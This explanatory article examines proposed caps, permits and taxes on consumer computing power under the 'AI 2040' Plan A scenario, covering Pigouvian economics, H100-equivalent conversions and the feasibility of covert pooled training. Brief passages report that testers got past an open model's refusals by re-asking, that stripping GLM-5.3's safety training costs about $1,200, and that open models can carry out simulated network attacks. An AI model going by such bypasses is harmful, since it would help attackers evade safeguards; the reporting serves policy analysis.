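# Permits, caps and taxes on unverified AI compute in consumer hardware

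## What is proposed, and the background it needs

A cap on consumer compute is a proposed legal limit on the total computing power in phones, laptops, games consoles and home graphics cards. It is meant to stop a state or organisation from secretly linking ordinary machines to train an AI system that the law forbids. Governments could hold the total down with tradable permits or a tax, and could exempt chips that manufacturers have made useless for training AI.

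The idea comes from the wider debate about how to control advanced AI. Several proposals would register and inspect every data centre that holds specialised AI chips. Most of the world's AI computing power would then count as verified, meaning that an inspector or a technical system can check its use. Consumer devices such as gaming PCs would stay unverified, because inspectors would not visit people's homes to check them.

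The fullest treatment of that gap is *AI 2040*, a policy scenario released in July 2026 by the US research nonprofit AI Futures Project. It recommends a course of action called Plan A. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040* but is not one of its six authors, spelled out the consumer provisions the same month in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten.

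### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power available for training or running AI models. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same project, defines as a single addition or multiplication in the running of a program. A number of FLOP is an amount of work, like the length of a journey, and FLOP per second is a speed. The H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, manages roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in AI training. Ten thousand H100s running flat out for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would therefore perform

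10,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The real figure would be lower, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The H100 is also used as a unit for measuring other hardware. The research group Epoch AI, for example, converts computing capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e) in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two. The unit makes it possible to compare a games console with a data centre, but it overstates how useful small devices are. Alexander points out that slow connections and limited memory keep large groups of small chips well below their combined raw capacity.

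In this debate, an AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres. Alexander's rough test for telling one from consumer hardware is price. An H100 costs about $40,000, so any device that costs less does not contain one.

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens each time somebody asks a chatbot a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, so a laptop can run small models that it could never have trained.

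Plan A treats training AI models very differently from running them. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the agreement halts all new training runs in its first year while companies keep running the models they have, and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm no training is under way. The consumer proposal also targets training. Plan A would stop big companies from training new open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) after 2030, but Alexander stresses that nobody would search people's computers for old ones.

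### Why regulators look to chips

A government that wanted to slow AI down could try to regulate the ideas, the software or the machines. Ideas spread through papers and staff who change jobs, and people can send software across a border in seconds. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, United Nations (2025) advisers called compute one of the most promising places to check on developers, partly because advanced systems need it. They described controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design as two ways to do this. The consumer proposal draws on both, since a cap limits how many chips reach the public and a redesign limits what those chips can do.

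The supply chain also makes AI compute easier to control. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the US and China, make new AI chips, and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. The data centres that house the chips are visible from space. Plan A also relies on the fact that, as Hamamoto puts it, an operator can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. The scenario's governments therefore prefer AI to advance through bigger training runs rather than cleverer methods.

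Only part of this reasoning applies to consumer hardware. Advanced phone and laptop processors are made in much the same few factories, so a government could count them as they leave. After that, they are spread among billions of users, and satellites can't locate them. A workable rule on consumer compute would therefore have to apply at the factory or the shop.

### How Plan A would control AI chips

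The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. They suppose that without intervention, superintelligence (AI that outdoes the best humans at everything) would arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo personally expects progress to be at least that fast. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed at a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated their own research by the end of 2028.

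In the story, the US proposes a deal to China in 2029 and China accepts. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Alexander describes the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing chips, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

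The rules for industry are fairly conventional. Chip factories and the companies that buy their chips would register with the government and accept inspections, and the buyers would need further permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register, and would have to show that they could withstand a cyberattack. Those that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either the American or the Chinese government halt them. Astral Codex Ten notes that cruder off-switches would have to be used until that technology is ready.

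Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, are the first that must declare their chips. Within a year, the accounting extends to every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. Hamamoto puts that threshold at about 2,800 H100e, which implies a world total of about 280 million. A household with a gaming PC has thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

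Kokotajlo summed up the proposal's purpose for Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible in case the deal collapses. AI would keep improving until about 2035, when it would match top human experts. Governments would then hold it at that level while researchers worked on making more powerful systems safe.

Alexander estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of AI chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. In Hamamoto's account, which draws on the scenario's main text, about 1% of sales lead to no known location, satellite images later reveal half of that, and governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest. One per cent of 280 million H100e is 2.8 million, enough for a serious covert project, meaning a secret attempt by a state or organisation to train a prohibited model. According to Astral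 Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it.

These percentages cover only AI chips. They exclude the phones and computers that the public owns, which Plan A handles separately.

### The consumer hardware proposal

Plan A would do nothing about consumer hardware at today's levels. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and Alexander doubts that even the Chinese government could secretly use that many. The worry is that if advanced AI set off an economic boom and factories made several times as many devices, somebody could gather the same compute from a smaller and less conspicuous share of them.

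The condition for acting, as Astral Codex Ten words it, is that consumer hardware production "seemed on track to grow to about ~twice current levels". It might then be necessary to take one of these courses:

- put consumer hardware under cap-and-trade, a legal limit on the total that the government divides into tradable permits;
- redesign consumer chips so that nobody can use them to train AI;
- do both, with cap-and-trade for chips of the ordinary design and no limit at all on redesigned ones.

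The trigger would be production heading for the doubled level, so governments would act before it got there. Alexander says consumer hardware would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Doubling between 2026 and 2035 means growing about 8% a year. AI compute grows far faster in the scenario, roughly tripling every year from the 280 million H100e implied for about 2029 to 60 billion in 2034.

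The mid-2030s date assumes no AI-driven boom, but the scenario includes one, with real GDP growing by about 50% in 2032 alone. If the output of phones and laptops grew at that rate, it would double in under two years. The proposal is therefore a precaution against a kind of growth that Plan A predicts but many of its critics do not expect.

Alexander's account is imprecise in places. The condition concerns annual factory production, but the mid-2030s date concerns the compute in consumer hardware. The two need not double together, since chips get faster even when sales are flat. Alexander also moves between cap-and-trade and a tax. In one passage, governments tax devices to bring production down to a safer level, while the closing list of costs describes a brief tax that would hold demand at about its 2034 level until manufacturers could design chips unfit for AI training. Alexander is firmer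 that nobody would have a laptop or phone taken away or need a licence to buy one. Alexander thinks manufacturers would more likely change their chips, after which there would be no taxes or limits.

Plan A also applies cap-and-trade to compute to limit the growth of the whole AI economy. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, nations use it to keep their economies from more than doubling in a year. According to Hamamoto's summary, the fees from compute and robot permits pay for a citizen's dividend. The consumer cap would instead be meant to keep unverified compute scarce.

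### Taxes, caps, permits and licences

A tax adds to the price of each unit and lets buyers decide how many to buy. With petrol duty, for example, the government sets the duty on each litre but can only estimate how many litres drivers will use. A cap fixes the total quantity and lets the price vary with demand, as when a fisheries ministry limits the season's cod catch.

A permit is a right to a stated amount of a capped total. New York, for example, limits the number of taxi medallions and lets owners sell them. In a compute scheme, a permit would let its holder sell or own a certain amount of consumer computing power, and permit trading would determine who got it.

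A licence is permission given to a particular person or firm, usually after some check on them. It need not limit how many people or firms can hold one. For example, everyone who passes the driving test can have a driving licence.

A tax and a cap could affect laptop buyers in much the same way. If manufacturers held the permits, they would pass on the cost, and buyers would pay more. A licence would require buyers to apply to an authority first. Plan A would license the companies that buy AI chips, not laptop owners.

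### Where the law stands

These measures are proposals within a scenario, and no government appears to have adopted a cap, permit scheme or tax aimed at consumer compute. The people who wrote Plan A think the plan as a whole is unlikely to happen. Hamamoto reports their estimates as 3 to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20%. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz urges serious study of the plan but declines to endorse it. The loudest objection among the reactions he surveys is that superintelligence is not coming any time soon. He also grants that the plan's economic projections are too optimistic, though not crazy. The economic doubt matters a good deal for consumer hardware, because without a boom the trigger would stay out of reach until the mid-2030s.

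Current law deals mainly with AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, show that those customers verify their own customers, certify the physical security of the sites where the chips end up, and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm their performance. The rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

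Only the most powerful consumer hardware falls under American export law. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains that high-end consumer graphics cards need a licence for export to China but qualify for a special exception. Export rules of this kind determine which foreign buyers may receive a chip, but they do not limit how much computing power the public may own.

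## Stating the harm: why a buyer's computer could be a cost to others

The usual economic argument for limiting what people may buy is that some purchases impose an external cost, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and seller that the price leaves out. The price of a gaming PC covers its parts, the factory, the shipping and the shop's margin. If the PC also makes it slightly easier for somebody to train a prohibited AI system, everyone shares that risk, but the price doesn't include it. People will then buy more PCs than they would if it did.

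The textbook remedy is a tax, and economists trace it to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920. As the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) explains in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Pigou's rule sets the tax on an activity equal to its marginal external cost, which is the harm to others from one more unit. In symbols,

t = MEC(Q),

where t is the tax on each device and MEC(Q) is the marginal external cost at the number of devices, Q, that people buy once the tax is in place.

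Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that shops sell 100 million gaming PCs a year at $800, that every $5 on the price puts off a million buyers, and that each PC imposes $50 of risk on the rest of the world. A $50 tax cuts sales to 90 million. The ten million people who drop out valued a PC at between $800 and $850, so they lose $25 each on average, or $250 million in all. The world avoids 10 million × $50 = $500 million of harm, which leaves a net gain of $250 million. (The $4.5 billion that the tax raises is not a loss, because the government can spend it or hand it back.)

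If the tax doubles to $100, twenty million people decide not to buy and lose $50 each on average, or $1 billion in total. The harm avoided is also $1 billion, so there is no net gain, and any higher tax would cause a net loss. A regulator therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the harm per device. This is hard to estimate for consumer compute, partly because people worry about two different harms, and only one of them depends much on the number of devices in the world.

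### Pooled training

Plan A's consumer provisions target pooled training, in which someone trains one model on many separate machines linked over ordinary networks. Plan A estimates that a frontier training run would need 5 to 10% of the world's devices. If that is right, one laptop, or even a thousand, would add practically nothing to such a run.

That share is too large to gather in secret, but it shrinks as the world's consumer compute grows. It would fall to between 2.5 and 5% if the total doubled, and to between 0.5 and 1% if the total grew tenfold, a possibility that Astral Codex Ten also raises. At some point a determined government could collect enough machines in secret. Nobody knows where that point lies, because it depends on how well intelligence agencies would spot the purchases or the network traffic.

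Pigou's rule gives odd results when risk rises unevenly with the number of devices. Suppose, using invented figures, that adding two billion devices would raise the chance of a successful covert project from zero to 1% a year, and that success would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion a year, or an average of $50 a year for each added device. But if the chance stayed at zero for the first 1.5 billion added devices and rose steadily to 1% over the last 500 million, the right tax would be zero at first and then $200 a year per device.

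A corrective tax on consumer compute would therefore be close to zero today and would rise sharply as the total approached a dangerous level. Plan A's trigger level is a crude version of the same idea. Because the rise is so steep, mistakes would do more harm, which is one reason a government might prefer a fixed cap to a tax.

### Misuse on a single machine

The other harm occurs when someone downloads a capable open-weight model and uses it to break into a company's computers or to get help with a weapon. This takes only inference, so it needs no network of machines, and one strong machine may be enough. The number of other devices in the world, whether three billion or six billion, makes no difference to the attacker.

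How serious this is depends on what open-weight models can do, and by late 2026 the best of them were close behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

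However, models of this class do not fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, an earlier release in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Even heavily compressed, it would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly eleven times what a top-end laptop has. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 743 billion parameters and needs at least eight data-centre chips, according to the cyber insurer Resilience.

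These very large models are the ones governments have tested for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested two open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and they simply asked again.

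Kimi K3 got further, reaching step 17 on average in ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

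GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and was stronger still. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test in which the US developer Anthropic asked models to build complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56. Vonk also reports that removing GLM-5.3's safety training costs about $1,200. The test probably makes the open model look closer than it is, since *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) combines several tests and puts it half a year or more behind.

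There is less evidence for laptops. The strongest candidate is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. It has 28 billion parameters and takes up 56 gigabytes at full precision. Users shrink it by quantisation, which means rounding each parameter so that it takes less space to store. At about four bits per parameter instead of sixteen, the file is 17 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, most of all on long tasks with many steps.

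In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running the compressed version on a high-end MacBook and a small desktop machine. The model explained how a large program handled logins, then wrote and tested a working file converter. It produced only 15 to 30 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and at its default setting it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

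Resilience's *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026) argues that criminals will not mind the wait, because they can leave the model attacking a target overnight and each retry costs only electricity. That is partly right, but an attack that takes weeks gives defenders more chances to notice it. The government testers allowed 100 million tokens for each run at The Last Ones, and a laptop would need between five and a half and eleven weeks to write them all. The real time would be shorter, because much of that total would be text the model reads, which is faster than writing.

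Willison was not testing for misuse, and no government institute seems to have published a hacking test of a model this small. Resilience sells insurance against such attacks, so it has reason to stress the danger. In its claims data, though, AI's main effect on clients' losses is still to speed up social engineering, in which criminals trick staff into handing over access.

The danger will probably grow. Using 2025 data, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. If the same lag held for hacking, a model like the Mythos Preview of April 2026 would run on a gaming PC by April 2027. It could easily take longer, because small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI agents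 of April 2026 made hacking much more widely available to people without special expertise. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, had earlier found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance.

### What a cap could and could not prevent

A cap on total consumer compute would do very little about these harms. If a government halved sales of new gaming PCs, an attacker would still need only one, would willingly pay more for it, and may already own it. Nobody can recall the model either, since people downloaded Qwen3.8-27B three million times in its first three days.

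To stop misuse through hardware, a government would have to limit the computing power of each device instead of total computing power. The limit would have to be below what a 17-gigabyte model needs, which would rule out many laptops used for video editing and games. It would also have to keep falling as small models improved.

Controls on the release of models look more promising. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models goes much further, but neither measure requires counting consumers' computers.

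Pooled training is therefore the only harm that a cap on total unverified compute could plausibly reduce. It is also the more speculative of the two harms, because nobody has yet trained a frontier model on home computers, while open-weight models already help people to hack.

### Charging owners or punishing culprits

Nearly all owners of consumer hardware are harmless, which is a decisive objection to taxing or capping it because of misuse. If one in a million buyers of the 100 million gaming PCs discussed earlier used the machine for an attack that did $10 million of damage, the hundred attackers would cause $1 billion of harm, an average of only $10 per PC.

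A tax of $10 on every PC would match that average but prevent almost none of the harm. Two million ordinary buyers would drop out, losing $10 million between them, while the attackers would pay the $10 and attack anyway. The tax would raise $980 million, enough to compensate most of the victims, so it might work as a kind of compulsory insurance. Under Pigou's rule, properly applied, each attacker would owe $10 million and everyone else nothing, but a shop can't tell which customers are attackers.

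Pooled training is different, because even harmless owners add to the risk. Each extra device makes it easier for a covert project to hide among the others. Antibiotics pose a similar problem, since every course of treatment adds slightly to bacterial resistance, though no single patient is to blame. A charge on all devices is therefore defensible in principle, as long as it reflects how much each device could contribute to training. The charge would be far higher for a gaming PC than for a cheap phone, and zero for a chip that was useless for training.

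The alternative is liability, which leaves the devices unrestricted and makes anyone who misuses one pay for the damage or go to prison. This burdens only the person responsible. For ordinary crime, it is plainly better than a tax on computers. But it depends on catching the culprit and on the culprit being able to pay.

If the police catch one attacker in ten, a fine has to be ten times the damage to deter as effectively as certain punishment would. For an attack that does $10 million of damage, the fine would be $100 million, which hardly any criminal has. Prison adds only limited deterrence, and none for people who expect to die in the attack. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help as a credible concern. If such an attack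 killed thousands, no court could make up for the loss.

Catching people is also harder when they run the model themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its Claude model to break into about 30 organisations. Resilience points out that Anthropic could do this because the group was using Anthropic's own service. When a model runs on a private laptop, no company has a usage log that police can demand. Even if police trace the machine, it may belong to another victim. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over other people's poorly protected models and use them to steal passwords.

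Liability is almost useless against pooled training. The most likely culprit is a government, which no foreign court can jail. The prohibition is also meant to stop a system whose effects might be impossible to reverse, so punishment afterwards would come too late. If the danger is real, governments have to prevent it, and a limit on hardware is one way to do that.

### The argument for a subsidy

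When an activity benefits outsiders, Pigou's rule implies a subsidy instead of a tax. Albrecht thinks compute may be such an activity. Albrecht is arguing against a tax on data centres and AI services, which some American economists and politicians had proposed to slow automation or to help workers who lose their jobs, but much of the reasoning also applies to home computers.

Albrecht gives two possible external benefits. The first is learning by doing. Manufacturers get better at making chips as they make more of them, so later buyers get cheaper chips without having paid for that experience. The second arises if compute is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Such a technology is useful in almost every industry and leads to inventions that the technology's makers didn't foresee and don't profit from. In that case, the makers and buyers of compute receive only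 part of its value.

With benefits included, the rule becomes

t = MEC(Q) − MEB(Q),

where MEB is the marginal external benefit. Suppose each gaming PC brings outsiders $20 of benefit. When the marginal harm is $50, the right tax is $30. At today's levels, where the harm from pooled training is close to zero, the right policy would be a $20 subsidy. Plan A's choice to do nothing yet is closer to that than an immediate tax would be.

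Albrecht does not recommend a subsidy, because the learning may stay inside Nvidia, in which case it is not an external benefit, and because nobody knows how to design the payments well. Albrecht also generally distrusts arguments from external effects, because people can assert whatever effect suits them. That objection applies equally to the harm, since the 1% chance and the $10 trillion loss in the earlier example are guesses, and a tenfold change in either would change the tax tenfold.

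Albrecht's other main objection matters less here. It rests on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax the goods businesses use to make other goods, because the tax makes production less efficient. This applies to an office laptop but not to a games console in a living room. The result also concerns taxes meant to raise money, whereas a tax that corrects a real harm makes the economy more efficient, even when businesses pay it.

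The blogger Bayesian Investor, who had earlier suggested taxing AI chips and similar hardware, conceded in a reply to Albrecht that such a tax is inefficient but defended it as a temporary emergency measure. If AI suddenly replaced a large share of workers, income-tax receipts would collapse just as welfare spending soared, and the government might face a debt crisis. Bayesian Investor turns to a compute tax only after finding that a 30% value-added tax, a 2% tax on land values and a 35% corporate tax would still leave a gap of a trillion dollars, and considers slower adoption of robots a minor bonus.

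It is doubtful that the emergency tax would raise enough. Albrecht quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, as saying that a compute tax would bring in only "a little bit of money". Bayesian Investor's argument also doesn't support taxing consumer hardware as a safety measure, because an emergency tax raises the most when people keep buying, whereas a corrective tax works by discouraging some purchases. The emergency rate would depend on the budget shortfall, and the tax would end when public finances recovered, regardless of how many laptops there were by then.

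## Deciding which devices count and adding up their compute

If a tax or permit is to reflect what each device could contribute to training, the regulator needs a common measure of that contribution. The H100e is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI calculates it from a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers, which is the fastest the chip could work, on paper, if it stored each number in eight binary digits:

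H100e = P / 1,979.

Here P is the device's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, and 1,979 is the H100's. Chips run faster but give less precise results when they use fewer digits for each number, so a fair comparison needs the same precision for both devices. At 16 bits, which is still common in training, the H100 performs about half as many operations, or roughly 10^15 a second.

### From the data sheet to H100e

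Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, shows how easily the conversion can go wrong. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second, which would make the card count as 1.7 H100s. But that figure is for 4-bit numbers, and it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. Halving it once to convert to 8-bit numbers and again to remove the assumption about zeros gives 838 trillion. The H100's comparable figure is 1,979 trillion, so the card counts as 838 / 1,979 = 0.42 H100e.

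Nvidia advertises 194 trillion operations per second for the RTX 4050, the graphics chip in many cheaper gaming laptops. This figure is already for 8-bit numbers, so the only correction needed is to halve it, which removes the assumed speedup from skipping zeros. The result is 97 trillion, or about 0.05 H100e, so about twenty such laptops have the compute of one H100.

Phones are harder to convert. The iPhone 16 has a "neural engine", a circuit for running AI models, that performs about 35 trillion operations a second. On that basis the phone counts as 0.018 H100e, so 57 phones equal one H100. However, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* that phone makers optimise their chips for inference, not training. If training could use only the phone's graphics processor, which performs roughly 2 trillion operations a second, it would take about 1,000 phones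 to match one H100.

Shen and colleagues calculate that 30 phones match one H100 because they compare the two devices at 32 bits. The H100 performs only 59 trillion operations a second at that precision, since Nvidia built it for shorter numbers. They also calculate that 60,723 phones could match the 2,048 chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But DeepSeek did most of that training at 8 bits, and the same calculation gives about two million phones when it uses the chips' 8-bit rate.

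### What the peak rate leaves out

A chip's peak computing rate is a reasonable guide to its usefulness only if the chip can hold its share of the model in memory, read data fast enough to avoid sitting idle, and exchange results quickly with other chips.

The most obvious limit on consumer chips is memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a 2026 paper on recognising training from a chip's own readings, lists the memory of nine Nvidia chips. The RTX 4050 laptop chip has 6 gigabytes, the RTX 5090 has 32 and the standard H100 has 80. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip has to store the corrections to each parameter as well as the parameter itself. An RTX 5090 can therefore train a model of about two billion parameters by itself, and the laptop chip can train one of fewer than 400 million.

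Owners can sometimes get around the memory shortage. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory. Some desktop computers already have plenty because their processor and graphics share one large pool. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (2026), the economist Brad DeLong rates one such machine, an Apple Mac Studio, at about 100 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the machine counts as only 0.05 H100e, but Apple sells versions with more memory than an H100.

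Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, is less of a problem for gaming cards. The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes a second, according to the hardware site TensorFeed, and the H100 about 3,350. The RTX 5090 therefore has roughly half the H100's bandwidth. Its peak computing rate is also roughly half the H100's, so slower memory hardly lowers the card's value any further.

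The links between chips differ far more. H100s in the same server can each send about 450 gigabytes a second to one another. Gaming cards in one PC have to use the connections on its main circuit board, which carry about 64 gigabytes a second. A machine on home broadband, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, can send 0.0075 gigabytes a second, or 1/60,000 as much as an H100.

Nvidia also deliberately slows its gaming cards for some of the arithmetic used in training. Training involves adding up long lists of products, and programmers often keep the running totals at 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up. An H100 does this at full speed, but an RTX 5090 drops to half speed, which cuts its value to 0.21 H100e. The compute a device supplies also depends on its hours of use, since a data centre runs its chips day and night, while a borrowed home PC might be free for eight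 hours a day.

No single number captures all of this. Epoch AI now publishes a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by that index in a year when its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A regulator could still use peak H100e as the official count, since anyone can check it against a data sheet, and apply discounts when estimating the danger.

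### Gaming cards gathered in a data centre

The most careful study of consumer chips as substitutes for AI chips dates from about 2024 and comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. IAPS simulated what would happen up to 2035 if Chinese organisations bought as many high-end gaming cards as they could and put them in data centres. It used published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing to estimate the loss of performance.

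IAPS describes three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. In the second, they spend enormous sums and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible and treats it as an upper limit. In the third, better enforcement forces them to rely partly on smuggling. A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third.

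High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and about five times faster by 2035. It estimated that the whole stockpile of gaming cards would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips, but thought this would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly.

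Newer hardware suggests that the gap between data-center chips and gaming cards is growing faster than IAPS expected. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 H100e, about six times an RTX 5090, or twelve times if the gaming card has to add up results at 32-bit precision. That gap is already larger than the one IAPS forecast for 2035, though the comparison is rough because these are peak rates and IAPS estimated training speeds. Nvidia has since started shipping a newer generation, Rubin.

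The price advantage has lasted better. At its launch price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 cost about $4,700 per H100e. An H100 at $40,000 costs more than eight times as much for the same peak rate, or about four times as much after allowing for the half-speed limit. Shops have often charged well over the RTX 5090's launch price, and newer data-centre chips are better value than the H100, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

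IAPS's buyer also avoids the worst problem with borrowing people's home computers, which is the slow connections between them. Cards in one building can share a fast network. Engineers know how to build one, though it costs money.

### Machines linked over the internet

During training, the machines repeatedly exchange updates so that each machine's copy of the model reflects the data processed by all the others. Each exchange includes a correction for every parameter in the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. One full exchange would take about eight days over a 60-megabit home connection. The original training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take 5,000 years at that speed.

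Engineers have greatly reduced this burden by making the machines exchange corrections less often and in a less precise form. This wastes some work, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In one set of experiments, going from one group of machines to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. For 100 million groups the factor would be about 36, although nobody has tested anything close to that number.

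Those experiments also assume that every participant can hold a complete copy of the model, which a phone or gaming PC can't do if the model is large. The project can split the model among machines, but they must then also exchange intermediate results. Epoch AI notes that this overhead becomes relatively smaller as models grow, and it expects neither slow connections nor unreliable machines to rule out very large runs. It sees a shortage of willing participants as the bigger obstacle.

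As of December 2025, the largest pooled training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Since 2020, the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years.

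From comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concludes that pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't catch up with frontier training runs this decade. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project in history, simulated proteins for medical research and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model like GPT-4 but not for a current one. The money invested in Bitcoin's machines, about $30 billion, would buy enough AI hardware for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

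Distributed training runs in 2026 have had mixed results. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train, and calls it substantially larger than earlier runs on computers around the world. *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller public run by the company Pluralis that used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days. That averages about nine thousand trillion operations a second, which 15 H100s could match at 30% of their peak. Alexander also points out that the largest successful run used AI chips in different places, not home computers, so these results overstate what consumer hardware can do.

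*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates runs in which one organisation controls many sites from runs in which independent contributors use their own machines. A government that secretly took over home computers would have the central control of the first kind of run but the hardware of the second. It would not need to recruit or trust volunteers, but the machines would communicate just as slowly as those in a volunteer run.

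The discounts multiply for a single gaming card. An RTX 5090 starts at 0.42 H100e and falls to 0.21 if it has to keep totals at 32 bits, then to 0.07 if it is available for eight hours a day. Dividing by six for losses across 10,000 machines leaves 0.012 H100e, so it would take about 85 such cards to replace one H100. The eight hours are an assumption, and someone who controlled the machines completely could run them all day.

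### The world's stock

The stock of AI chips is fairly well known. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted 100 million by December 2027, which now looks about right or slightly low.

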